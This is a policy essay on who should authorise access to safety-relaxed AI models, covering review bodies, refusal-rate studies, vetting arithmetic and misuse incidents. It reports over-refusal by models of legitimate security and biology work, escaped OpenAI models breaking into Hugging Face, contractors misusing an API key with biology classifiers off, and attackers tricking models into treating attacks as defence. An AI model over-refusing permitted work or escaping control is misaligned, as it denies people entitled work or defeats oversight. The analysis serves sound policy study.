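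Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described three tiers in Microsoft's podcast about the study. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds which of them the screening software caught, and the third contains the computer code. She said the team had concentrated on reasons to refuse access, expecting that most applicants should be able to get it. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and are invited to reply if they disagree. IBBIS can then correct its own mistakes, but nobody outside IBBIS reviews the decision. Neither account gives a target time for the committee's decision.

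Designing the arrangement took far longer than fixing the software. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two, and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Experts gave contradictory advice, and referees for *Science* asked for details the team had withheld. Later teams can copy the arrangement, and IBBIS was already discussing similar ones with other holders of risky biological data.

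IBBIS has no model to sell, but it isn't a complete outsider, since Alexanian co-wrote the study whose data it guards. Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the programme permanently. An endowment gives a donor less influence than a grant renewed every year, and Microsoft describes no role for itself in choosing applicants. The agreement allows for removing restrictions when the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

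### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

Microsoft chose to hand its data to an outside gatekeeper, but Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forces companies to accept an outside decision on whether researchers get internal data. The article covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request the data to study risks to society, such as how a platform's recommendations spread disinformation or affect children.

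The decision belongs to the national regulator in the country where the company has its European base. For many of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also explain why they need the data, show that they can protect it and promise to publish their results free of charge. They may apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the company's regulator makes the final decision.

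If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to respond. It can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

Researchers could first apply under the detailed rules on 29 October 2025. The regulator has up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and must give reasons for a refusal. The rules let a company that disagrees with the regulator ask for mediation, but they create no special appeal for researchers, who have to rely on ordinary national procedures and courts.

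These reviewers work for the state, but the Act forbids them to take instructions from other public authorities or from companies. Their decisions are also legally enforceable. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers. Neither IBBIS nor a committee set up voluntarily by developers could fine anyone.

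Article 40 gives researchers data about how a service operates, so a terrorism researcher couldn't use it to obtain a safety-relaxed model. But it shows that legislators can let someone other than a system's owner decide who may study it.

### Delay and uneven standards

The hospital analyst with malware on the ward computers can't wait 16 weeks, or even the week that the faster genome committees take. Independent review of routine work would need to come close to Anthropic's two-day target, or defenders would turn to a model that didn't require such review.

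A committee can give simple requests less attention than hard ones. DIRECT, a European diabetes research consortium, divided its data access committee into three levels. *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* describes how a small executive group approved straightforward requests immediately. The group referred harder ones to the full committee, which could pass them to the management board. Staff at a review body for AI models could likewise take no more than a day to approve a hospital's request to analyse malware, and leave the virologist's request to specialists.

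An epidemic would be a harder test of independent review. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal to restrict the most dangerous pathogen data, and suggests that the restrictions would probably have covered much early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Vaccine developers and public-health agencies needed such findings quickly. Reviewers could approve some laboratories in advance, but an unknown team with a useful idea would still have to wait for approval.

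More uniform procedures could make committees more consistent. NIH now requires its controlled databases to use committees that follow standard materials. It has also proposed barring its institutes from adding their own requirements to its genomic data policy, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, wants the federal government to replace incompatible access requirements with one agreement covering the use of biological data.

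Standard forms would save applicants time but wouldn't settle disagreements about risk. A body that published anonymised decisions would show applicants how it had treated similar requests, though it would have to leave out details that pointed readers towards dangerous ideas.

### Dependence on institutions

All three arrangements favour applicants who have an employer. NIH rejects requests from personal email addresses and doesn't let graduate students or postdoctoral researchers apply themselves, although they can work on a senior colleague's approved project. Article 40 requires affiliation with a research organisation. IBBIS is the most flexible of the three, and NTI's framework also lets reviewers accept a reasonable explanation at some stages.

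An employer is worth involving because it can confirm who someone is, supervise them and discipline them if they break the terms. But some people Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that measures of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A terrorism researcher at a small charity might know more about a captured manual than a professor and still find it harder to prove their expertise. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess such cases.

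A researcher can also lose access because of a failing elsewhere in the institution. In October 2025 a research institute at Wake Forest University announced that it had to pause access to dbGaP and other controlled databases because the university wasn't yet ready to meet NIH's stricter new security standards. The standards included 110 complex controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). The affected researchers hadn't necessarily done anything wrong, and an independent committee couldn't have restored their access by approving their projects.

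Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of NTI's interviewees said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of the subjects they study. An independent body could ease that fear by keeping applicants' names from the government, but it would then find it harder to use the government's knowledge of hidden threats.

### Funding and liability

Reviewers need pay, computers and legal advice. Lawson and colleagues surveyed genome committee members, and 71% said their job description didn't formally include committee work. Half reported that requests were increasing. A body that handled applications for several large AI models could hardly depend on people fitting reviews around another job.

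Each source of money for an independent review body creates a difficulty. Developers can afford to pay, but might threaten to stop if the body refused too many of their customers. Governments may want influence in return for funding. High application fees would exclude small charities. Microsoft's endowment avoids most of these problems, but it supports access to the data from only one study. Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy that didn't depend on how many applicants the body approved.

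Liability may be harder to solve. Two of the organisations in NTI's case studies, a small foundation and an international funder of vaccine research, worried about legal claims arising from the data or tools they share. If reviewers approved someone who then released a pathogen, a non-profit organisation couldn't afford to compensate the victims. A law could protect reviewers who had acted carefully, but the victims would then have to seek compensation elsewhere, probably from the developer.

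A developer that might be held liable for the reviewers' mistakes would have good reason to demand a veto. It could reasonably want to suspend a user immediately if it saw signs of an attack. But if it could also refuse approved applicants without explanation, the independent body would only be giving advice. The American board that assessed two bird flu papers in 2011 could likewise recommend restrictions but not impose them.

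### What a body for AI models would need

To do more than advise, an independent body would need either a law like Article 40 or contracts in which developers agreed to follow its decisions. Its reviewers couldn't judge a request for relaxed safeguards without knowing what the model can do once they are relaxed, whereas a genome committee can judge a research plan without knowing how the database works. The developer would therefore have to share test results before a decision and report any misuse after an approval, and there would have to be limits on how much of a customer's work the reviewers could read.

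The body would also need specialists in several fields, a fast route for routine requests, published deadlines and an appeal heard by people who hadn't made the original decision. None of the three arrangements offers all of these. The body would need the government to run security checks on some applicants, and the government might not be willing to give reasons for the results. Like a developer, the body couldn't authorise anything the criminal law forbids.

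Several proposals cover parts of this work. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) recommended a managed access platform for biological design tools, and the 2026 framework develops the idea. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to an access platform for its own biological AI tools, but it funds and uses such tools, so it would not be a neutral reviewer. Toh and Jain's proposal also covers general-purpose models, but it gives more detail on sorting systems into tiers than on judging individual applicants.

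As of early December 2026, no independent body appears to decide who may use safety-relaxed versions of several companies' general-purpose models. IBBIS comes closest in biology, but it controls access to data and code from a single study. A group of developers could start with a small trial in which an outside panel hears appeals from applicants they have refused. The developers would still make the first decision quickly, and the panel's rulings would show how often independent reviewers disagreed with them.

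## The view that analysts should not need permission

Some researchers object to having to apply for permission at all, even if an appeals panel would help people whom a developer had wrongly refused. They point out that attackers do not ask permission. A criminal can download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and use it where no developer can monitor it, while an analyst whose employer allows only hosted models must accept their refusals. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, called this an "asymmetric disadvantage", according to Soni and Singh in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

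Supporters of this view would rather punish harmful acts than require analysts to get permission. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. A prosecutor has to prove the crime in court, where the accused can respond, but a developer can refuse an applicant who has done nothing wrong without explaining why.

Supporters of this view differ over how far to go. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that developers should make frontier hacking abilities widely available in hosted models, watch for abuse and respond quickly. Analysts would no longer have to apply for access, but developers would still monitor use, though Saxe also wants more open-weight releases. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". *When Guardrails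 Go Wrong* accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting people, but compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on how responsibly people use it.

### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the log to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running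 the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

*The safety penalty* (2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, says that switching models delayed the response, though Hugging Face didn't say by how much. It adds that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch far more easily than most victims. A hospital would probably have had no second model ready. OpenAI soon brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but OpenAI had an unusual reason to help because its own models had done the damage.

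The case is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about criminals, because the intruder was a developer's own model in a test that had gone wrong, and nobody had chosen an open-weight model to avoid access restrictions. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

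### Complaints from security researchers

Other specialists were also moving some of their work off hosted models. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, even inside the trusted access programmes. He said this pushes serious researchers towards models like GLM, which they can run locally without anyone's approval. An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that, outside Anthropic's programme, the tools become almost useless once they detect security work. Mark Dowd, a prominent vulnerability researcher, disliked the idea of large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable.

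Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that asking a model to exploit a bug can be an essential step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. Although NCC Group (2026) had announced in June that it was joining OpenAI's invitation-only partner programme, Anley objected that nobody can cleanly separate offensive requests from defensive ones, which is a problem for approved users too.

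Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, called the vetting programmes infantilising. His team uses frontier models for reverse engineering but prefers local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits, because a sensitive flaw could leak from a cloud service or end up in training data. Crowdfense buys undisclosed flaws from researchers, so secrecy matters a great deal to it, and it would probably keep this work off hosted models even if nobody had to ask permission. Ending the vetting requirement would bring back only some of the researchers who have left.

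People who don't specialise in security run into the same refusals. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding tool for easy security improvements to a product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer resented having to wait days for approval, hand over an ID or passport and give up any exemption from data retention, though some organisations can keep theirs. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a team reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. By September, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) was reporting that refusals had pushed security vendors to combine several models and to host open-weight ones themselves.

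### How often models refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse requests from defenders. Its 2,390 prompts all came from defenders in an American student competition, in which teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. These figures count vague answers that avoided the useful details as refusals. All three models dated from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

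Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't help. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as those saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. People may mention authorisation more often when they ask for something that looks risky, which could explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation from the requests that mentioned it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks.

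Some suspicion of users' claims is justified, because Soni and Singh report that attackers in recent break-ins tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defence. A claim that anyone can type deserves little weight, although it shouldn't count against an honest user. This supports some form of trusted access, because authorisation needs to reach the model in a way that a stranger can't fake.

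Three studies measured AI refusals in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked models to plan protein-design work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research tasks, most with data files to analyse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put direct questions to a larger set of models.

| | Legitimate requests | Models | Share refused |
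|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 design requests about ordinary human proteins | 19 | Claude Opus 4.7: 76.6%; GPT-5.5: 57.9%; GLM-5: 0.4% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 tasks adapted from published research | 10, in 16 set-ups | 7% to 74%, depending on the set-up |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 harmless questions, some close to dangerous topics | 52 | Under 2% for most models; 21% to 24% for the two strictest, both Claude models |

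Refusal rates depend heavily on the kind of request. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless protein-design requests but hardly any of Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions. The results for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 are harder to explain, because it refused 91.5% of the harmless requests in *RefusalBench* but fewer than 30% of the prompts in *BioTIER* that experts had written to be refused. A single test is not enough to justify choosing or condemning a model.

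Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks that hid a hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that could be identified as a toxin from the attached file. The agents refused between 1% and 62% of these, and nearly every set-up refused the legitimate tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The filters apparently reacted to words such as "pathogen", which a careful attacker would avoid but virologists use in their ordinary work.

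This is the best evidence that gates mostly stop the wrong people, but it has limits. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hidden hazards to get past simple screening, and they don't consider all their legitimate tasks perfectly safe. When Weidener and colleagues tried 15 explicitly harmful requests, the stricter models (all four Claude models and GPT-5.5) refused every one. But more caution didn't always improve safety. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, though both refused every request in the most dangerous group of the main test.

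### Researchers without an institution

Permission is hardest to get for people who work alone. An independent security researcher can apply to both companies for the lower tier, and WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* says some applicants report approval within a business day. The higher tiers are closed to individuals, though, so a freelancer who reports flaws for rewards can get help with malware but not with the exploit that would show a supplier why a flaw matters.

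Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high costs and shifting barriers make it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently. The experts Axios interviewed said that defending against AI-driven hacking doesn't require those models. If they are right, refusing a hospital access does less harm than the complaints suggest, provided the hospital has the staff to run an alternative.

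One remedy is for such organisations to get access through someone who already has it. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, a joint letter, calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI through trusted security providers. A hospital would not have to apply itself, but it would depend on its provider. Cisco Talos suggests that organisations in the same sector could pay for a shared model and set its safeguards themselves. They would have to agree on the rules, and in an attack on the whole sector they would all need the model at once. Their analysts would still need permission, but fellow defenders would give it.

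### Safe harbour for people who test models

Testing a model's safeguards may itself break the developer's terms. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for researchers. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. They would also not suspend these people's accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could confirm who was a genuine researcher, and researchers could appeal against suspensions. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for such protection, according to Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing*.

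The proposal stops the company under test from being the only judge. It doesn't remove the need for permission entirely, since somebody may still have to vouch for the researcher.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its promise to security researchers so that it also covered academic research on model safety. Later in 2024, Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find jailbreaks that worked across many topics. Invitations and rewards help people a developer already trusts, but they don't protect uninvited critics.

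In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful output, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption, and the Librarian of Congress accepted its advice. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from Section 1201 could not change. That reasoning is fair, but the decision leaves researchers dependent on the companies' goodwill. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it's unclear whether this covers coaxing a dangerous or racist answer out of a model.

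A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban someone. It would do little for the hospital analyst, who wants to use the model as a tool, because it doesn't make the model answer.

### How far open-weight models trail

If a criminal can get the same help from an open-weight model, restricting access to a hosted model prevents very little. In July 2026 Saxe described open-weight models as "only a few months behind". Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* estimates that any American lead is about the same length. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model and better supporting software to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws, and Kimi K3, a new open-weight model that rivals the American ones. Both estimates come from opponents of tight controls, and neither is based on a measurement of the gap in hacking or biology.

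The gap between restricted models and other available ones probably varies by task. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports on a June 2026 letter in which security leaders wrote that other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the ability that had led the government to block Fable. But Alex Stamos, who defended Fable, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. Restricting Fable may therefore have been nearly pointless while restricting Mythos still kept some capability from attackers.

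When hosted models refuse biology questions, a malicious user can easily get answers to most of them from an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered 95% of the 398 prompts that Marshall and colleagues thought models should refuse to answer for the general public. However, they counted incorrect answers too, and they note that open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones, so the answers may not be as good as those the best hosted models could give.

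If the gap is six months, restricting access keeps a new ability from most attackers for that long, and defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. A fixed flaw stays fixed, so even a short head start can do lasting good. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a hospital that updates its systems twice a year could still be exposed when the six months end. Denying access to capable defenders also wastes part of the head start.

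This is an argument for admitting defenders quickly and for dropping a restriction once freely available models can do what it restricts. Each new frontier model would open a new gap over freely available ones, so developers would have to keep reviewing which abilities still need restricting. None of the access schemes described so far sets an expiry date for its restrictions.

A few months would help defenders less in biology than in software, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers, while nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The time would still help some defenders. Companies that screen DNA orders, for example, could use it to update their software.

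### Punishment after the harm

The economist Steven Shavell compared regulation in advance with liability afterwards in a 1984 article. He argued that liability works better when the people doing something understand its risks better than a regulator would, and that it costs less to run because the courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong. Both points support letting the hospital analyst work without permission, since the analyst knows what the malware is doing on the ward and will almost certainly do no harm.

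Regulation works better than punishment after the fact when those responsible could never pay for the damage or would probably escape. Many ransomware gangs operate from countries that won't hand them over, so the threat of prison is weak even for ordinary hacking. After a deliberate epidemic, no sentence could make up for the deaths, and an attacker who expected to die would have little to fear from a court.

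Open release makes this problem worse because nobody can recall the copies. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that users can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which could make releasing one catastrophically irreversible. Waiting also harms people, such as victims of an attack that a better tool would have stopped, but a developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later.

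Saxe's proposal for hosted models is reversible, because a developer that found many people misusing a widely available model could restore a safeguard the same day. That is probably enough protection for malware analysis, where one harmful answer rarely adds much to what an attacker already has. It may not be enough for the most dangerous virology, because a capable attacker may need only a few useful answers, and monitoring has to catch the misuse before the attacker has copied them.

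## Whether vetting can keep misuse out

Whoever authorises it, trusted access depends on vetting to keep dangerous people away from a model with relaxed safeguards. Vetting can fail in four ways. A reviewer may approve a malicious applicant. An approved user may later become malicious, as the FBI concluded Bruce Ivins had after years of legitimate work with anthrax. Someone may steal an approved user's account. Finally, approved users may pass on what they learn to a friend, a buyer or a government that demands it.

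Vetting helps directly only against applicants who already intend misuse. It can make login theft a little less common if the reviewer also asks how applicants protect their logins. But a reviewer can't predict which applicants will later decide to misuse the model, and vetting doesn't stop approved users from sharing its answers with others.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It stops nine malicious people, admits one and refuses about 500 legitimate analysts. Under 2% of the people it refuses are malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

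Vetting has still reduced the share of users who mean harm, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 approved users. That share is *p* in the earlier formula, and it is now roughly a tenth of what it was.

Now suppose that thieves steal one approved account in 1,000 each year. They would take about nine accounts, compared with the one approved for a malicious applicant. If nobody notices the thefts, about one account in 1,000 will be in the wrong hands within a year, the same share as before the vetting.

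| Change to the example | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious share of those refused | Accounts stolen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 100 malicious applicants instead of 10 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 9 |
| Vetting stops 50% of malicious applicants | 5 | 500 | 1.0% | 9 |
| Vetting wrongly refuses 1% of the rest | 1 | 100 | 8.3% | 10 |
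| Thieves steal one account in 10,000 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% | 1 |

With the original numbers, stricter vetting would achieve little. Even if reviewers caught all ten malicious applicants, the number of accounts in the wrong hands after a year would fall only from about ten to about nine. Cutting thefts to one in 10,000 instead would reduce the number to two. Theft is the larger problem unless it is rare or malicious applicants are much more common than one in 1,000.

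Whether vetting is worth the refusals depends on the harm at stake. Compared with admitting everyone, vetting keeps out nine malicious people and turns away 500 honest ones. This is worthwhile if the harm each malicious user would do is more than about 55 times the benefit each honest user loses. The ratio may well be lower than that for help with analysing malware, but it could be many times higher for help with making a virus spread more easily.

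The 90% is an average over very different applicants. Someone with a borrowed passport will probably fail, but a state intelligence service can afford to run a genuine company with qualified staff. The applicants who could do the most harm are likely to be the hardest to catch, so a scheme that stops 90% of malicious applicants could prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

Letting rejected applicants try again also changes the result. If every attempt had the same odds, a second round would admit about 475 of the 500 honest people and only one of the nine malicious ones, which is a strong argument for allowing it. But after ten rounds, more than six of the original ten malicious applicants would have got in. Real attempts aren't independent, because a freelancer without an employer may fail each time for the same reason, while a liar may learn which documents convince the reviewer. Allowing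 one or two retries, with a person reviewing the case, would provide most of the benefit.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on who is malicious. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* relays a WIRED report that the White House told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean company and approved Project Glasswing partner, over alleged links to China. The company denies the links.

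### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security companies early notice of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Members get technical briefings and proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, before the public learns of the flaw, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. They use the notice to update their own products so that customers get some protection as soon as possible. An attacker could use the same briefing to break into computers whose owners haven't yet installed Microsoft's fix.

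The Wire China (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among the programme's roughly 100 members, and cited experts who worried that security firms, state agencies and hacking groups in China are not clearly separate. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking information from the programme. Demonstration code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature had appeared online, and the researcher who discovered the flaw recognised his own data in it. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a leak had helped hackers attack Exchange, its email server software.

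A third suspected leak concerned SharePoint, software that organisations use to share documents. A researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. ProPublica reported that Microsoft found Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July. The company released a patch on 8 July, but the hackers got round it and Microsoft had to issue another. Researchers identified more than 100 compromised servers, including some at government agencies, universities and energy firms. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helped Anthropic build its nuclear-risk classifier.

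Microsoft investigated whether a member had tipped off the attackers. The main public reason for suspicion is timing. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* says that the probing of servers began only hours after some members received details of the flaw. This suggests a leak, but the hackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone connected with the contest. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* notes that Microsoft didn't publish its findings or name the firms it later restricted. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether a leak happened.

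In July 2025, Microsoft nevertheless limited what it shares with some members. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the limits apply to members in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". That includes China, where a 2021 regulation gives companies 48 hours to report flaws in their products. These members now receive a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

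Background checks cannot solve the problem created by the legal duty to report. A Chinese firm could be honest with Microsoft, employ nobody with bad intentions and still have to tell its government what it knows. Microsoft responded by giving members under this duty less information, which limits the damage from a leak whether or not anyone intends harm. The rule is also better targeted than the June 2026 nationality ban on Fable and Mythos, because it is based on a duty that makes leaks likely. However, customers of honest Chinese firms may wait longer for protection, and the rule does not address leaks by a corrupt employee at a member company in Europe or America.

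Leaks can be easier to trace with a hosted model than under Microsoft's arrangement. Microsoft sent much the same material to many companies, which made it hard to work out who had leaked it. A hosted model writes a separate answer for each user, so a developer that keeps conversations could search them for the leaked text. This wouldn't work if the user had reworded the answer.

### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

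Penetration testers use the program Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers and binds them to usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Even so, criminals and state-backed hackers have used it widely for years, mostly through cracked copies, which are older versions altered to run without a valid licence.

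In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service, which employed more than 100,000 people. They took over more than 80% of its IT system, and the service had to go offline. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices using cracked copies over two years. None of these attackers had to pass Fortra's vetting, so stricter checks on buyers would have made little difference once the copies were in circulation.

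Going after the unauthorised copies worked better. Fortra, Microsoft and a non-profit that shares security information among health organisations obtained a court order that helped them get internet providers to take criminals' servers offline. Police in several countries ran a parallel operation, which ended in July 2024. They flagged 690 internet addresses, and providers had taken down 593 of them by the time The Record published *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years, though the company has an interest in a good result. Some criminals had also switched to similar tools that anyone can download free, so attacks probably fell by less than the number of copies did.

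The same problem is harder to solve with an open-weight model, because its users need no licence and can run it without connecting to a server that the police could take down. Fortra's customers receive a working program that someone can copy, whereas an approved user of a hosted model such as Mythos gets only answers. Unless the weights leak, the developer of a hosted model can end a thief's access and know that no copy remains, though it cannot take back what the thief has already learned.

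### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without approval since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous person familiar with the matter, documents, and screenshots and a live demonstration from the group.

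The longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describe how the group got access. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at a contractor. The group then guessed Mythos's online location, using details leaked from a start-up working with several AI developers. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage, and stuck to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's systems.

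Anthropic published its findings in a risk report in August, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data.

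Anthropic has confirmed that people without authorisation used the model for about a fortnight. The dates and the contractors match Bloomberg's story, so the two accounts very probably describe the same incident, though The Next Web doesn't make the connection. Only one anonymous source says the group's motives were harmless. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. Lindner offered no evidence for this, and none has emerged since.

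Nobody in this case deceived the reviewers who chose Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The contractors had permission for some work and went beyond it, and if Bloomberg's source is right, they shared the access with friends. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip rather than from monitoring. A system that screens for dangerous requests will tend to miss an intruder who uses the model to build websites, although an intruder with worse intentions would have had to make more dangerous requests.

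The same risk report disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic's safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged conversations, so staff had no alerts to review.

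Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found a handful that might be dual-use but no clear misuse.

This is some of the only available evidence on how common malicious users are. If there was no misuse among the 50,000 people, a standard statistical rule implies that the true rate among people like them is below about six in 100,000, far less than the one in 1,000 in the worked example. But these people had taken a job rating a model's answers, and most had no reason to think the filters were off. A trusted access scheme attracts people who want what the ordinary model refuses, so the rate among its applicants could be much higher. The automated search may also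 have missed some misuse.

### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why checking each request separately isn't enough to detect misuse. Some recent misuse involved logins stolen from business customers, and this is hard to detect unless the developer can see that an account's activity has become unusual. Sophisticated attackers also spread their work over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5.

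A single account may reveal little about misuse. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look normal for any one customer. The accounts used generally available models. Creating thousands of accounts would have been far harder if each had needed the company registration and professional record that Anthropic requires for its upper tiers, so vetting and monitoring support each other here.

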